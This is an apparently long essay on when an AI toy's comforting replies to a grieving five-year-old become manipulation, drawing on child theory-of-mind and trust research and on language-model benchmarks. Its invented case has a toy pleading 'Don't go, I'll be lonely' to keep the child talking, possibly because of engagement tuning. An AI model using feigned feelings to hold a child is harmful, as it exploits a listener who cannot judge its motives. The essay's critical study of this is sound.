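# Comfort and manipulation when the listener cannot yet reason about intent

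## The problem, with an example

Emotional support and manipulation both influence a person through their feelings, and people mostly tell them apart by the speaker's motives. Calming someone down is support when a friend does it for that person's own good, but it is probably manipulation when a salesman does it to close a sale. Listeners who can reason about motives can partly judge this for themselves. Young children mostly can't yet, so they depend on the speaker, or on another adult nearby, to have their interests at heart. Parents, teachers and advertisers have long spoken to young children, but this old ethical question has become a practical one now that companies also sell apps and toys that hold open-ended conversations with them.

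### A dead hamster and four replies

Take an invented case. A five-year-old girl's hamster died this afternoon. At bedtime she is alone in her room with a stuffed rabbit that contains a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She tells it: "I'm sad, and I have to go to bed." The toy could give any of these replies:

- It could name the feeling and send her to her father: "You're sad because your hamster died. You looked after him every day, so of course you miss him. Go and tell your dad, and ask him for a hug before you get into bed."
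- It could distract her with a song: "Let's sing the sheep song! One sheep, two sheep, three sheep jump the gate. Now you do number four."
- It could tell her a kind untruth: "Don't be sad. Your hamster is only sleeping. He's warm and cosy and he's having a dream about you."
- It could plead with her to stay: "Don't go, I'll be lonely without you."

Any of the four replies might stop her crying. The one that names the feeling is true, and it ends the conversation by sending her to someone who can hug her. The song contains no information. It distracts her, as a tired parent might, and whether that is good probably depends on whether she goes to sleep after one song or goes on to a fifth and sixth.

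Telling a child that a dead hamster is asleep is kind but untrue. It may make her afraid to go to sleep herself, and she will find out it isn't true when the hamster doesn't wake up. Many loving grandparents have told the same story anyway.

The girl arrived with a need of her own, but after the plea she is supposed to meet the rabbit's apparent need, which she can do only by staying up. As far as anyone knows, the rabbit doesn't get lonely when the room is empty. The manufacturer may well gain if she stays, for instance if it sells subscriptions and families renew the ones their children use most.

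Most adults would probably approve of the first reply, object to the plea and disagree about the two in between. The reason for this ordering is less clear. Truth does not fully explain it, since the song is neither true nor false. Nor does the wording, since few people would mind a grandmother saying "Don't go, I'll be lonely without you" at the end of a visit. She would really be lonely, and everyone would understand that the child was going home anyway.

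### The question she cannot ask

An adult who got the plea from an app could defend herself by asking, "Why is it telling me this?" She would then stop hearing the sentence as news about the rabbit and start treating it as something that somebody produced for a purpose. She could trace that purpose to the company and see that the company gains if she stays. Then she could believe the sentence less, or laugh at it and go to bed. This defence does not always work, since adults can fall for flattery even when they have seen through it.

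A five-year-old knows that people want things, but she cannot yet reliably consider that a friendly speaker may want something other than what the friendly words suggest, and then adjust what she believes. That ability takes years to develop.

The motive is also harder to find with a toy than with a human speaker, because the rabbit does the talking but the company has the commercial interest. Even a child who has learned to be wary of a cousin who wants her sweets would look for the motive in the rabbit. And perhaps nobody at the company wrote the sentence or wanted it. A language model composes its replies on the spot, so a developer who tuned one to keep users talking could end up with such pleas without choosing them.

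The girl also cannot tell that the good reply, "go and tell your dad", is for her sake, so her calm afterwards is poor evidence about which kind of reply she got. She might even like the plea best, because it is nice to be needed when you are five and have just lost the animal you looked after. But a child's inability to check the motive behind an influence does not by itself make the influence wrong. Every night, parents settle children who cannot question their motives, and few people would object.

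Usually an adult makes up for what the child cannot do. If her father were standing in the doorway, he would hear the plea and could ask the question for her. It is less clear how often an adult is nearby. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a British Standards Institution (BSI) survey of 1,000 UK parents. Over half would let their children use AI toys or devices unsupervised, although they worried about the responses the toys would give. Fewer than half (46%) thought their child could tell an AI from a human.

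Marketing may make supervision even less likely. Huxiu's *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026), an article on the Chinese toy market, reports that manufacturers pitch AI toys to parents as screen-free education, although the toys' main selling point is emotional companionship. A mother who thinks she has bought an educational toy has little reason to listen to her child's conversations with it.

### Terms

To ask why a speaker is saying something, a listener needs *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to other people and use these to predict what they will do. The girl has some of this ability. She knows that her father will look for her in her bedroom because he thinks she is there.

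*Comforting*, or emotional support, means acting to relieve another person's distress or help them bear it, for their sake. The motive matters here because the song could be meant to comfort her or to keep her in the conversation, and the recording would be the same either way.

*Rational persuasion* means influencing someone by offering reasons or evidence they can weigh. *Coercion* means influencing someone by force or threat, which leaves them no acceptable option but to comply. A father who explains that his daughter will be too tired for tomorrow's party if she stays up is using rational persuasion. If he picks her up and carries her to bed, he is coercing her, though mildly and with every right to do so.

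None of the toy's replies fits cleanly under either heading. The reply that names the feeling comes closest to persuasion, since it tells her something true and suggests a sensible next step, but much of its effect would come from the warm tone. The plea contains no threat, but a five-year-old could easily hear it as a threat that her friend will be unhappy and it will be her fault.

*Manipulation* usually means objectionable influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable and how much the term covers. A broad enough definition would include singing to a crying child, while a narrow one might exclude even the plea if nobody intended it.

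A *companion chatbot* is a conversational AI product, in an app or a toy, built to form an ongoing personal relationship with its user. In June 2026 the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice on "emulated empathy", which the chair of its working group describes in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*. The practice covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or agents and that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user. "Emulated" here means that the product produces the signs of sympathy, whether or not it feels anything.

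*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* adds that these products draw users into talking about themselves, and that the care they perform can support or undermine a user's autonomy. For example, the same rabbit might send the girl to her father one day and plead with her the next.

There is no sharp line between companion chatbots and ordinary ones. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age, gives the example of a pupil who asks a chatbot for help with a maths problem and then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The software hasn't changed, but the pupil is now using it as a confidant.

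### How many children are in this position

The best recent figures on chatbot use come from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026) reports that 81% of children had used a chatbot in the past six months and that 64% of adults had used one recently.

Accounts of the research differ on which children the 81% refers to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to ages 11 to 17. Children of the Digital Age applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17, and the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) uses the same age range without limiting it to internet users. Neither range includes five-year-olds. The wider one matches Ofcom's sample of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, surveyed in August and September.

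Most of this use has little to do with comfort. Among children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and about 9% for company or someone to talk to (children could give more than one reason). If 81% of children online use chatbots, that 9% is about 7% of all children online. In earlier research, from May, Ofcom (2026) found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The two figures come from different questions and are percentages of different groups, so they are not evidence of a fall.

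The share is much higher when researchers ask what the conversations feel like instead of what they are for. The *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, found that 35% of children who had used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend. Among vulnerable children, half said so. Almost a quarter of the users had asked for advice, and 12% said they talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to speak with. The 9% in Ofcom's survey therefore probably underestimates how many children get something like comfort from a chatbot, since a child who asks what to do about a quarrel may not think of that as company. None of these surveys shows whether the conversations helped or harmed the children.

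Younger children use AI chatbots too. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites a September 2026 report by the Irish charity CyberSafeKids in which 55% of surveyed primary pupils aged 8 to 12 used them. Huxiu reports that the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed 8,563 school pupils in 2025 and found that over 60% had used AI. Primary pupils were more likely than older ones to chat with it or confide in it, while senior secondary pupils mainly used it to study. Only 32.1% of families had rules about its use.

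Below the age of eight the evidence gets thin, and hardly any of it concerns toys that talk back:

- THE Journal's *Research* (2025), an education-technology magazine's account of a survey about children aged eight and under, puts the share who use AI for learning at one in three. That is some way from confiding in a toy. A different finding from the same survey is closer to the girl's situation: as THE Journal reports, roughly one in five children use devices for purposes such as comfort or at meal times.
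- BSI's headline figure, that half of UK children have an AI toy or device, sounds like the missing number. But The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) explains that it covers everyone aged 16 and under and includes smart tablets.
- In Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), a poll by an American nonprofit that advises families on media, nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy for their children or considered buying one. The poll's headline figure does not separate the buyers from those who only thought about it.

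Nobody knows how many five-year-olds talk to an AI toy at bedtime, but sales suggest that the number is growing. Huxiu puts the Chinese market for AI toys at 29 billion yuan in 2025, with annual growth above 50%. In the United States, CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026) describes toys that companies market to young children and that run on technology similar to ChatGPT's.

The evidence on what the toys are like is somewhat better. Common Sense Media (2026) tested three of them, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and found that all three have design features that create emotional attachment in young children. It therefore recommends no AI toys for children aged five and under, and extreme caution from 6 to 12. The testers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, so the advice for the youngest children goes somewhat beyond what they tested.

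### Other listeners, and the word "yet"

Some adults may be in a similar position. Dementia can take away the ability to work out why someone is telling you something, and some people with an intellectual disability never fully acquire it. But many people with either condition judge motives well, so a diagnosis alone is not enough to show that someone lacks this ability. Kind untruths will be familiar to anyone who has looked after a widow with dementia who keeps asking when her husband is coming home.

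*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* goes further and argues that vulnerability can emerge while someone is using a companion, so nobody can list all the vulnerable users in advance. That seems right, but it is a different problem from that of a listener who cannot yet reason about intent. A lonely man who has come to rely on a chatbot over several months can usually still ask why it urges him to stay, though he may not want to hear the answer.

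Children are different because their ability to reason about intent is growing. In a few years the girl will be able to look back on what the rabbit told her and ask the question she could not ask at the time. So it makes sense to consider what she would think of each reply at twelve. She might be grateful for the song, forgive the story about sleep, and see "I'll be lonely" as a trick. Someone with advancing dementia will have no such later point of view, but may have wishes from before the illness that a carer can respect.

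The replies may also affect how she grows up. A child who hears every night that leaving makes a friend lonely could come to expect all friends to feel that way. One who hears "go and tell your dad" gets some practice taking her troubles to people. Nobody has followed children with talking toys long enough to know how large such effects are.

The right amount of protection also changes as she gets older. A toy that steered every sad remark towards a parent would suit her at five but would probably annoy her at eleven, when she might have good reasons to want to talk to someone else first. Common Sense Media gives separate advice for children under 6 and children aged 6 to 12. This is a rough way of allowing for the change, because it uses a single cut-off for an ability that develops at different speeds in different children.

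## What children can infer about a speaker's intent

A child needs several abilities to recognize that "Don't go, I'll be lonely without you" may be manipulative. She has to know that a statement can be false and that a speaker may want her to believe it anyway. She also has to notice who gains if she believes it, and she may have to do all this while tired and sad. Psychologists have mostly tested these abilities one at a time. Some appear at about three and others not until eight or later, so there is no single age at which children start to reason about intent.

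### False beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In their story, which *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* retells, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the green cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves it somewhere else. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the green cupboard, since Maxi doesn't know the chocolate has moved. A child who names the new place has answered from her own knowledge instead of Maxi's.

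A child could also get this wrong because she has lost track of the story, so experimenters add control questions. *Shall I Trust You?* describes a version about two siblings and a ball, in which the experimenter also asks where the first sibling put the ball and where it really is. In another version, without a story, the experimenter shows the child that an M&M box contains a key, then asks what someone who has never looked inside would expect to find.

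*The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* puts the typical age for passing at four to four and a half. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, likewise describe a robust improvement at age four, citing the 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson. The change is gradual, though. *The medium helps the message* reports an experiment with success rates of 34% at three, 57% at four and 84% at five. The change also comes later in some places. *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind* reports that 7 of 28 four-year-olds, 13 of 27 five-year-olds and 19 of 27 six-year-olds passed in a Japanese sample. At five, the girl can probably work out that someone else is mistaken, but this isn't certain.

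Researchers still disagree about what passing or failing a false belief task means. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six with a task that did not require them to set aside what they knew. The younger children passed as often as the older ones, which suggests that the classic task underestimates three-year-olds.

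Other evidence suggests that the false-belief task overestimates what four-year-olds understand. Once children pass it, they often start to fail control tasks in which the character's belief is true. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, compare two explanations. Four-year-olds may assume that anyone who hasn't seen something will get it wrong, without reasoning about beliefs at all. Or they may understand beliefs but be confused by a question that seems too easy.

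### The dispute over infants

Infants may track beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. Mascaro and Morin describe experiments in which 18-month-olds expected a truthful message to correct someone's false belief, and others in which infants used pointing to tell an adult something the adult didn't know.

Researchers dispute whether this amounts to understanding minds. Cognition and Culture's *Why reading minds is not like reading words* sets out two sceptical readings, by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith. Heyes thinks simple associations explain the results and the infants aren't reading minds. Frith thinks they are, but with an early system that differs from the one older children use to reason explicitly. Some laboratories have also failed to reproduce well-known infant findings, especially those based on where infants look. The evidence that infants understand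 beliefs is therefore weaker than it seemed in the 2000s.

The dispute makes little difference to how easily a young child can be misled. Mascaro and Morin accept much of the infant evidence but still find three-year-olds remarkably gullible. They argue that three-year-olds have most of the concepts they need but don't use them, because they expect people to tell the truth. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017) tested this idea in three studies with 125 children. Three-year-olds could hide information and lie in simple settings, but tended to be honest when the same settings also let them inform someone. Four-year-olds could treat a statement as false but still trusted deceptive informants.

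The dispute might matter when deciding whether to warn a young child. If she already has the concept of deception, a warning could prompt her to use it. But Mascaro and Morin describe a game in which an adult pointed to one of two bowls and kept the sticker if the child chose wrongly. The experimenters told the children that this adult was "tricky", and the children saw after every round where the sticker had been. Despite the warning and ten rounds of false advice, the youngest children, who were three, had still not learned to pick the other bowl.

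### Beliefs about beliefs

In 1985 Perner and Wimmer extended their method to second-order belief, which is what one person believes about another person's belief. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* gives a typical story. Ayla moves some chocolate from a drawer to a toy box while Murat is out of the room. Murat sees her through the window, but she doesn't notice him. The child then has to say where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate.

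The answer is the drawer, because Ayla doesn't know that Murat knows to look in the toy box. Five-year-olds tend to say "the toy box", which is where Murat will actually look. They have worked out what Murat believes but not what Ayla thinks he believes. Children usually begin to pass such tasks at about six or seven.

First-order reasoning is enough to deal with a speaker who is mistaken. If the girl's little brother tells her that the hamster is asleep, she only has to think that he doesn't know it is dead. A speaker with a hidden motive is harder to see through, because the girl has to think about what the speaker wants her to believe.

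Even simple flattery takes several layers of reasoning about other people's minds to detect. *The direct way may not be the best way* describes a story that researchers have used with children, in which a boy at a new school wants a place on a team. He tells Max, who can choose him, "I bet you are a very fast runner." To see through this, Max has to realise that the boy wants him to believe that the boy admires him. The rabbit's plea has much the same structure, because the girl would have to suspect that somebody wants her to believe that the rabbit wants her company.

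Some kinds of distrust probably don't require second-order reasoning. A child can learn a rule such as "don't believe the other team" without thinking about anyone's thoughts. But the rule helps only when she can tell who is on the other team, so it may not help with a cuddly toy, which doesn't look like an opponent.

### Whom children believe

Experiments on trust are closer to the girl's problem than the story tasks are, because the child has to decide whether to act on what someone tells her. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of children aged three to five. Even three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one, but children understood that what a known liar told them was false only from about age four. When the experimenters described the speaker as intending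 to deceive the child, children also began to recognise the lie at around four, and they kept improving through their fifth and sixth years.

Children's preference for kind speakers comes first, and it offers no protection against a friendly manipulator. It may even make them easier to manipulate, since a toy company can easily make a toy rabbit sound nice. In *Young children trust kindness over expertise*, Jarrett (2013) describes research by Asheley Landrum and colleagues and warns that children may assume someone who seems nice is trustworthy and competent, even if the niceness is an act.

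Three- and four-year-olds also often trust an adult they have seen mislead someone else. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) showed 90 children, 30 each at ages three, four and five, videos of one adult advising another about which of two boxes held a sticker. A "helper" always pointed to the right box and a "tricker" always to the wrong one. The same person then advised the child. According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011), three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers. Four-year-olds could say which adults were liars but often took their advice anyway. Only the five-year-olds used what they had seen when they chose a box themselves.

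Speech seems especially hard for the youngest children to doubt. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds either heard a false claim about where a sticker was or saw the experimenter mark the wrong place with an arrow. Both groups first searched in the wrong place. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard the claim went on believing it. One explanation is that children this age trust familiar ways of communicating more than unfamiliar ones. Another is that the children who saw the arrow may have decided it meant "not here", which they could do without distrusting the experimenter. If the first explanation is right, a small child would find a toy that talks harder to doubt than one that flashes a light.

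In these experiments the children had evidence about the speaker's character. The girl has none about the rabbit, and would have to infer its motive from what it stands to gain. Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello tested this kind of inference in *Why should I trust you?* (2018) with 47 five-year-olds and 48 seven-year-olds. Each child looked for a ball in one of two boxes, and a puppet had seen which box it was in. In the cooperative version, the child and the puppet each won a sticker if the child found the ball. In the competitive version, the puppet won only if the child failed. The experimenter checked that the child understood who would win what, then left the room. The puppet then whispered a location to the child, which was always wrong.

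| Children who disbelieved the puppet's first hint | Puppet as partner | Puppet as rival |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 0 of 24 | 6 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Some five-year-olds consider a speaker's incentives without prompting, but about three-quarters believed a rival who had an obvious reason to mislead them, as did slightly more than half of seven-year-olds. Children seem to do better when they know from the rules that someone might mislead them. Stengelin and colleagues cite an earlier game in which the children knew that giving hints was part of play and that the hinter would gain from their mistakes. About half of the five-year-olds and almost all of the seven-year-olds were sceptical at first.

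One false hint was enough for 20 of 23 five-year-olds to disbelieve the rival. But 13 of 24 also disbelieved the partner, who had no reason to trick them, so many seem to have been reacting to the bad advice rather than the motive. A child can learn this way only if she finds out that the advice was false. The children in the game found out when the ball wasn't where the puppet had sent them, but nothing in the girl's bedroom will show her that the rabbit wasn't lonely.

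Discounting, or believing a statement less because the speaker gains from being believed, develops later still. Mills and Keil's *The Development of Cynicism* (2005) reports two experiments on it, and Jarrett's *You would say that* (2005) describes them in more detail. In the first, 60 children with average ages of six, eight and ten heard stories such as one in which Michael runs a race for a prize and the finish is too close to call. The eight- and ten-year-olds, like adults, were more willing to believe Michael if he said he had lost than if he said he had won. The six-year-olds did the opposite, apparently because they assumed that someone who wants to win will win.

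In the second experiment, children learned whether the claim was true. If it was false, they had to explain it as a lie, a mistake or an unintended bias. Even six-year-olds tended to call a false claim a lie when it served the speaker and a mistake when it didn't. They could connect self-interest with lying once they knew the claim was false, although six-year-olds in the first experiment had not used self-interest to doubt a claim beforehand.

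Only the oldest children, aged about 12, often chose bias over lying as the explanation for a particular claim. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports that children first recognize bias at about seven, when they already rate other people as more prone to it than themselves. The ages probably differ because the questions differed in difficulty. It is easier to agree that people can be biased than to pick bias over lying to explain a particular claim.

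A child would probably have to be older than eight to discount the rabbit's plea. Children who hear the story are told that Michael wants the prize himself, but the girl would have to think of a company she has never met.

*The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* reports that Chinese four- and five-year-olds judged a lie more kindly, and were more inclined to regard it as true, if both sides gained than if only the liar did. The five-year-olds were better than the four-year-olds at spotting the untruth, and they gave it more weight. Children of this age might therefore forgive "your hamster is only sleeping", and might just as readily forgive a rabbit that says they will both be happier if the girl stays.

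### What children think machines know and feel

A child who distrusts a rival in a game might still never think about a machine's intent. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged five and six made up stories with a chatbot called Fluffo, with a parent, and with both together. Fluffo was a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4. Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, five in each category.

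| Average score out of 5 | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Feelings such as happiness and sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |

The children distinguished between the chatbot and their parents, but on average they credited the chatbot with most of the feelings on the list. A child with these beliefs has no reason to find a lonely rabbit odd. Kim and colleagues also asked whether Fluffo wanted or preferred things, which matters most for judging its motives, but they had to drop those answers because more than half of the children's data were missing. The study therefore doesn't show whether five-year-olds think a chatbot has aims.

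Children seem to treat feelings as a sign of good character. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with 287 children aged six to nine, who saw pictures of robots that differed only in colour. The experimenters described one robot as able to think, one as having emotions, one as having bodily sensations such as hunger, and one as having none of these. In the first study, children rated the emotional robot nicest, at 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.32 for the thinking robot and 1.48 for the one without a mind. They trusted the thinking robot more than the emotional one for facts, but had no preference between the two in a social situation. A toy that says it gets lonely is claiming to have emotions, so the plea may lead the girl to think the rabbit is nice as well as feel sorry for it.

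The design of chatbots encourages such beliefs. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies and identified supportive companionship as one of four things that lead children to see chatbots as human-like. When a conversation breaks down, children often explain the failure in human terms. In the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, Emily Goodacre, a researcher on the university's study of AI toys, points out that the toys often affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship is.

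Children also often prefer machines to people as sources of information. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged four to six whether they would put science questions to a voice assistant such as Alexa or to a person. Most chose the assistant, whether the person was another child or a teacher. They also preferred its explanations. When the person was another child, it made no difference whether the assistant's explanation was informative or merely reworded the question. The results were more mixed when the person was a teacher. However, the comparison somewhat favored the assistant, because the children chose between a device they knew and a picture of a stranger.

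The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), by Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, reports that seven-year-olds already say they prefer smart devices to parents, teachers and friends when they want to know a fact. This preference may be reasonable, since a device can often answer a question such as how fish breathe better than a parent can.

It is more surprising that children sometimes prefer a machine's advice about people. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment that Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University published in September 2026. Children aged six and eight heard 21 questions and chose whether ChatGPT's voice mode or their own parent, waiting by a phone in a nearby room, should answer each one. They chose ChatGPT more often for questions about reading other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without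 saying anything. Haber and colleagues cite earlier research in which children mostly used voice assistants for facts rather than personal matters. Perhaps newer chatbots seem more like confidants. Novelty may also explain part of the result, since the children could ask their parents any day. Whatever the reason, a child who asks a chatbot such questions may eventually ask it whether it is being honest with her.

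However, it seems clear from other findings that children do not automatically trust or like anything that talks. Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* reports that among children aged three to five, the younger ones were more willing to accept information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted any source that had been wrong. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who played with AI toys in a group at the University of Washington. They were curious at first but became frustrated with the toys and hostile to them. The sample was small, and a toy that annoys children in a group may still appeal to a child alone in bed.

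Children may still trust too readily well after they can reason about motives. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils aged 10 to 18 built their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 trusted theirs more than the quality of the design justified, while the older pupils' trust was closer to what the design deserved. The two groups also differed in setting and teaching, so age may not be the cause.

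### Having a concept and using it

Many of the children in these experiments understood more about a speaker's intent than they used when deciding whether to believe the speaker. Vanderbilt and colleagues' four-year-olds recognised liars but still followed their advice. Some five-year-olds believed the rival puppet even though they had just explained correctly that it would win if they lost. These children were calm, had only a sticker at stake and had attentive adults nearby.

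Children, at least the youngest, find it harder to doubt someone they are attached to. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, found that three-year-olds kept trusting a familiar teacher after hearing her name objects wrongly, while four- and five-year-olds adjusted their trust. The girl is five, old enough to lose some confidence in a friend who is plainly wrong. But the rabbit has only told her how it feels, which she can't check.

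None of the experiments described here tested children who were tired or upset. Such children might be more gullible, because doubting a friend takes effort and self-control, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Mascaro and Morin report that Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013), in *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, found no robust link between self-control and vigilance across five studies with 212 children. The studies compared different children with each other, so the same child could still become easier to mislead when she is exhausted. Apart from self-control, a grieving child may also believe the plea because she would like it to be true.

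Adults can help a child use what she knows. Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant* summarises a study of four- to seven-year-olds, which found that from the age of four to five, children trusted someone who had seen through a dishonest speaker more than someone who had been fooled. So if the girl has heard her father doubt the rabbit before, she may believe him when he says it won't really be lonely. Training may also help. *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) reports that teaching children to reason about minds made them better at resisting strangers, although strangers are easier to teach about than a favourite toy.

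The ages in this table are approximate. They come from calm children in short experiments, many of them in Western countries, and a tired child may well do worse.

| Ability | Typical age | Influence it helps a child detect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring kind speakers to mean ones | 3 | Advice from someone openly unkind |
| Understanding that someone can hold a false belief | 4 to 5, later in some samples | Honest mistakes |
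| Recognising a lie when warned about the speaker | From 4, improving to 6 | Lies by someone the child knows to be a liar |
| Rejecting advice from someone seen tricking others | 5 | Repeated tricks that the child has watched |
| Doubting a speaker who openly gains from misleading her | Some at 5, about half at 7 | False hints from a rival |
| Reasoning about beliefs about beliefs | 6 to 7 | Flattery and pretended feelings, if she thinks to question them |
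| Discounting self-serving claims | 8 | Boasts and other claims where the speaker's gain is plain |
| Explaining a false claim by unintended bias | About 12, with first signs at 7 | Sincere but one-sided advice |

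## What changes when the speaker reads minds far better than the listener

A speaker's theory of mind exceeds a listener's when the speaker can work out what the listener believes, wants and will do better than the listener can work out the speaker's beliefs, wants and plans. The gap can be wide even if the speaker is only moderately good at reading minds, because the listener may be much worse at it. The girl with the toy rabbit can seldom tell why a friendly voice says what it says, so a language model doesn't need superhuman insight to be well ahead of her.

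People who say an AI "has theory of mind" often conflate three abilities: answering questions about characters in stories, keeping track of what a real user thinks and feels, and using that knowledge to change what the user believes or does. A model can be good at one and poor at another, and the third matters most for the girl.

### Characters in stories

Story tests have the longest history. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski (2024) gave GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks, and that the model solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman (2023) had already raised doubts by slightly altering such stories so that the character would no longer be mistaken; GPT-3.5 often answered as if nothing had changed. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that several models of that period beat children aged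 7 to 10 on first-order beliefs but did worse on second-order ones.

Some of the older tests were easier than they looked. If four friends watch together as someone moves a cake, a question about what one thinks another thinks a third thinks a fourth believes sounds hard, but the answer is just where they all saw it go. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in one well-known test depended on four separate events. It introduces new stories in which every layer of belief rests on a different event. On these, GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of the first-order questions correctly, 62% of the second-order ones and 32.5% of the fourth-order ones. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 69.5%, 33% and 16% correctly. People got only a third of the questions right overall, but they could not reread the stories.

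Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of who saw what and who knew about it. When You and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol list only those facts and left the rest to an ordinary program, accuracy on fourth-order questions was 76%, compared with 42% when the model reasoned step by step in words. They didn't test children, but five-year-olds usually fail much simpler second-order questions, so the best of these models are probably better than the girl at answering such questions about stories.

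A model can, however, answer correctly without anything like a child's understanding of minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces how a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, gets false-belief questions right. One group of its internal components detects that some representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. This mechanism may not be specific to beliefs, since a photograph can also be out of date. The experiments leave open whether the model also has machinery specifically for beliefs.

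The test closest to "your hamster is only sleeping" is *TactfulToM*. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations in which one character tells another a white lie and others may know the truth. They asked nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, whether the statement was true, why the speaker said it, and who knew enough to recognise the lie. People scored above 85% on every kind of question, but even the best model recognised both the falsehood and the kind motive in fewer than half the cases.

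The models did unusually well on soothing lies about subjects such as death. Liu and colleagues think this is because such stories are familiar, and a model can recognise them without following the conversation. Motives were harder to identify. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but gave it only about 30% of the time when answering in its own words. A model of that generation could therefore have told the girl the story about sleep with little grasp of why people tell it. Newer models may well do better.

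### Real users

A character in a story believes whatever the author decided, but a real child may say she is fine when she isn't, or not know what she feels. The test also changes if the model has to act on what it infers. *BASIS* (2026) notes that most research checks whether models can report a mental state, and much less checks whether they respond well when a user's request rests on a mistake. If the girl asked the rabbit to remind her to feed the hamster tomorrow, a model that just set the reminder would have missed the most important thing about her state of mind, which is the mistaken belief behind her request.

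Researchers often use a second language model to play the user, because this is cheap and lets them assign the user's feelings. *RealCompanion* (2026) objects that a simulated user has only the desires it was assigned, so a model's success at reading it is weak evidence that the model can read people.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques that raise scores on story tests, two based on prompts and two on further training. They applied these to GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with both simulated and real users. None of the techniques reliably helped simulated users with mathematics, programming or editing. In simulated counselling and emotional support, the better techniques raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations, with clear gains in listening and empathy.

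Real users showed no significant preference for the improved versions of either model. A hundred people each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work, and ranked anonymous replies over three rounds of conversation. The gains may have been too small to notice, or the participants may have wanted different things from the conversation. Both base models are now old, so the study is better evidence of the gap between tests and conversations than of what current models can do.

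In the emotional-support conversations, reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks raised Llama's empathy score by 0.09 but lowered its ethics score by 0.40. A company that trains a toy to seem more understanding therefore cannot assume that the training also makes the toy safer.

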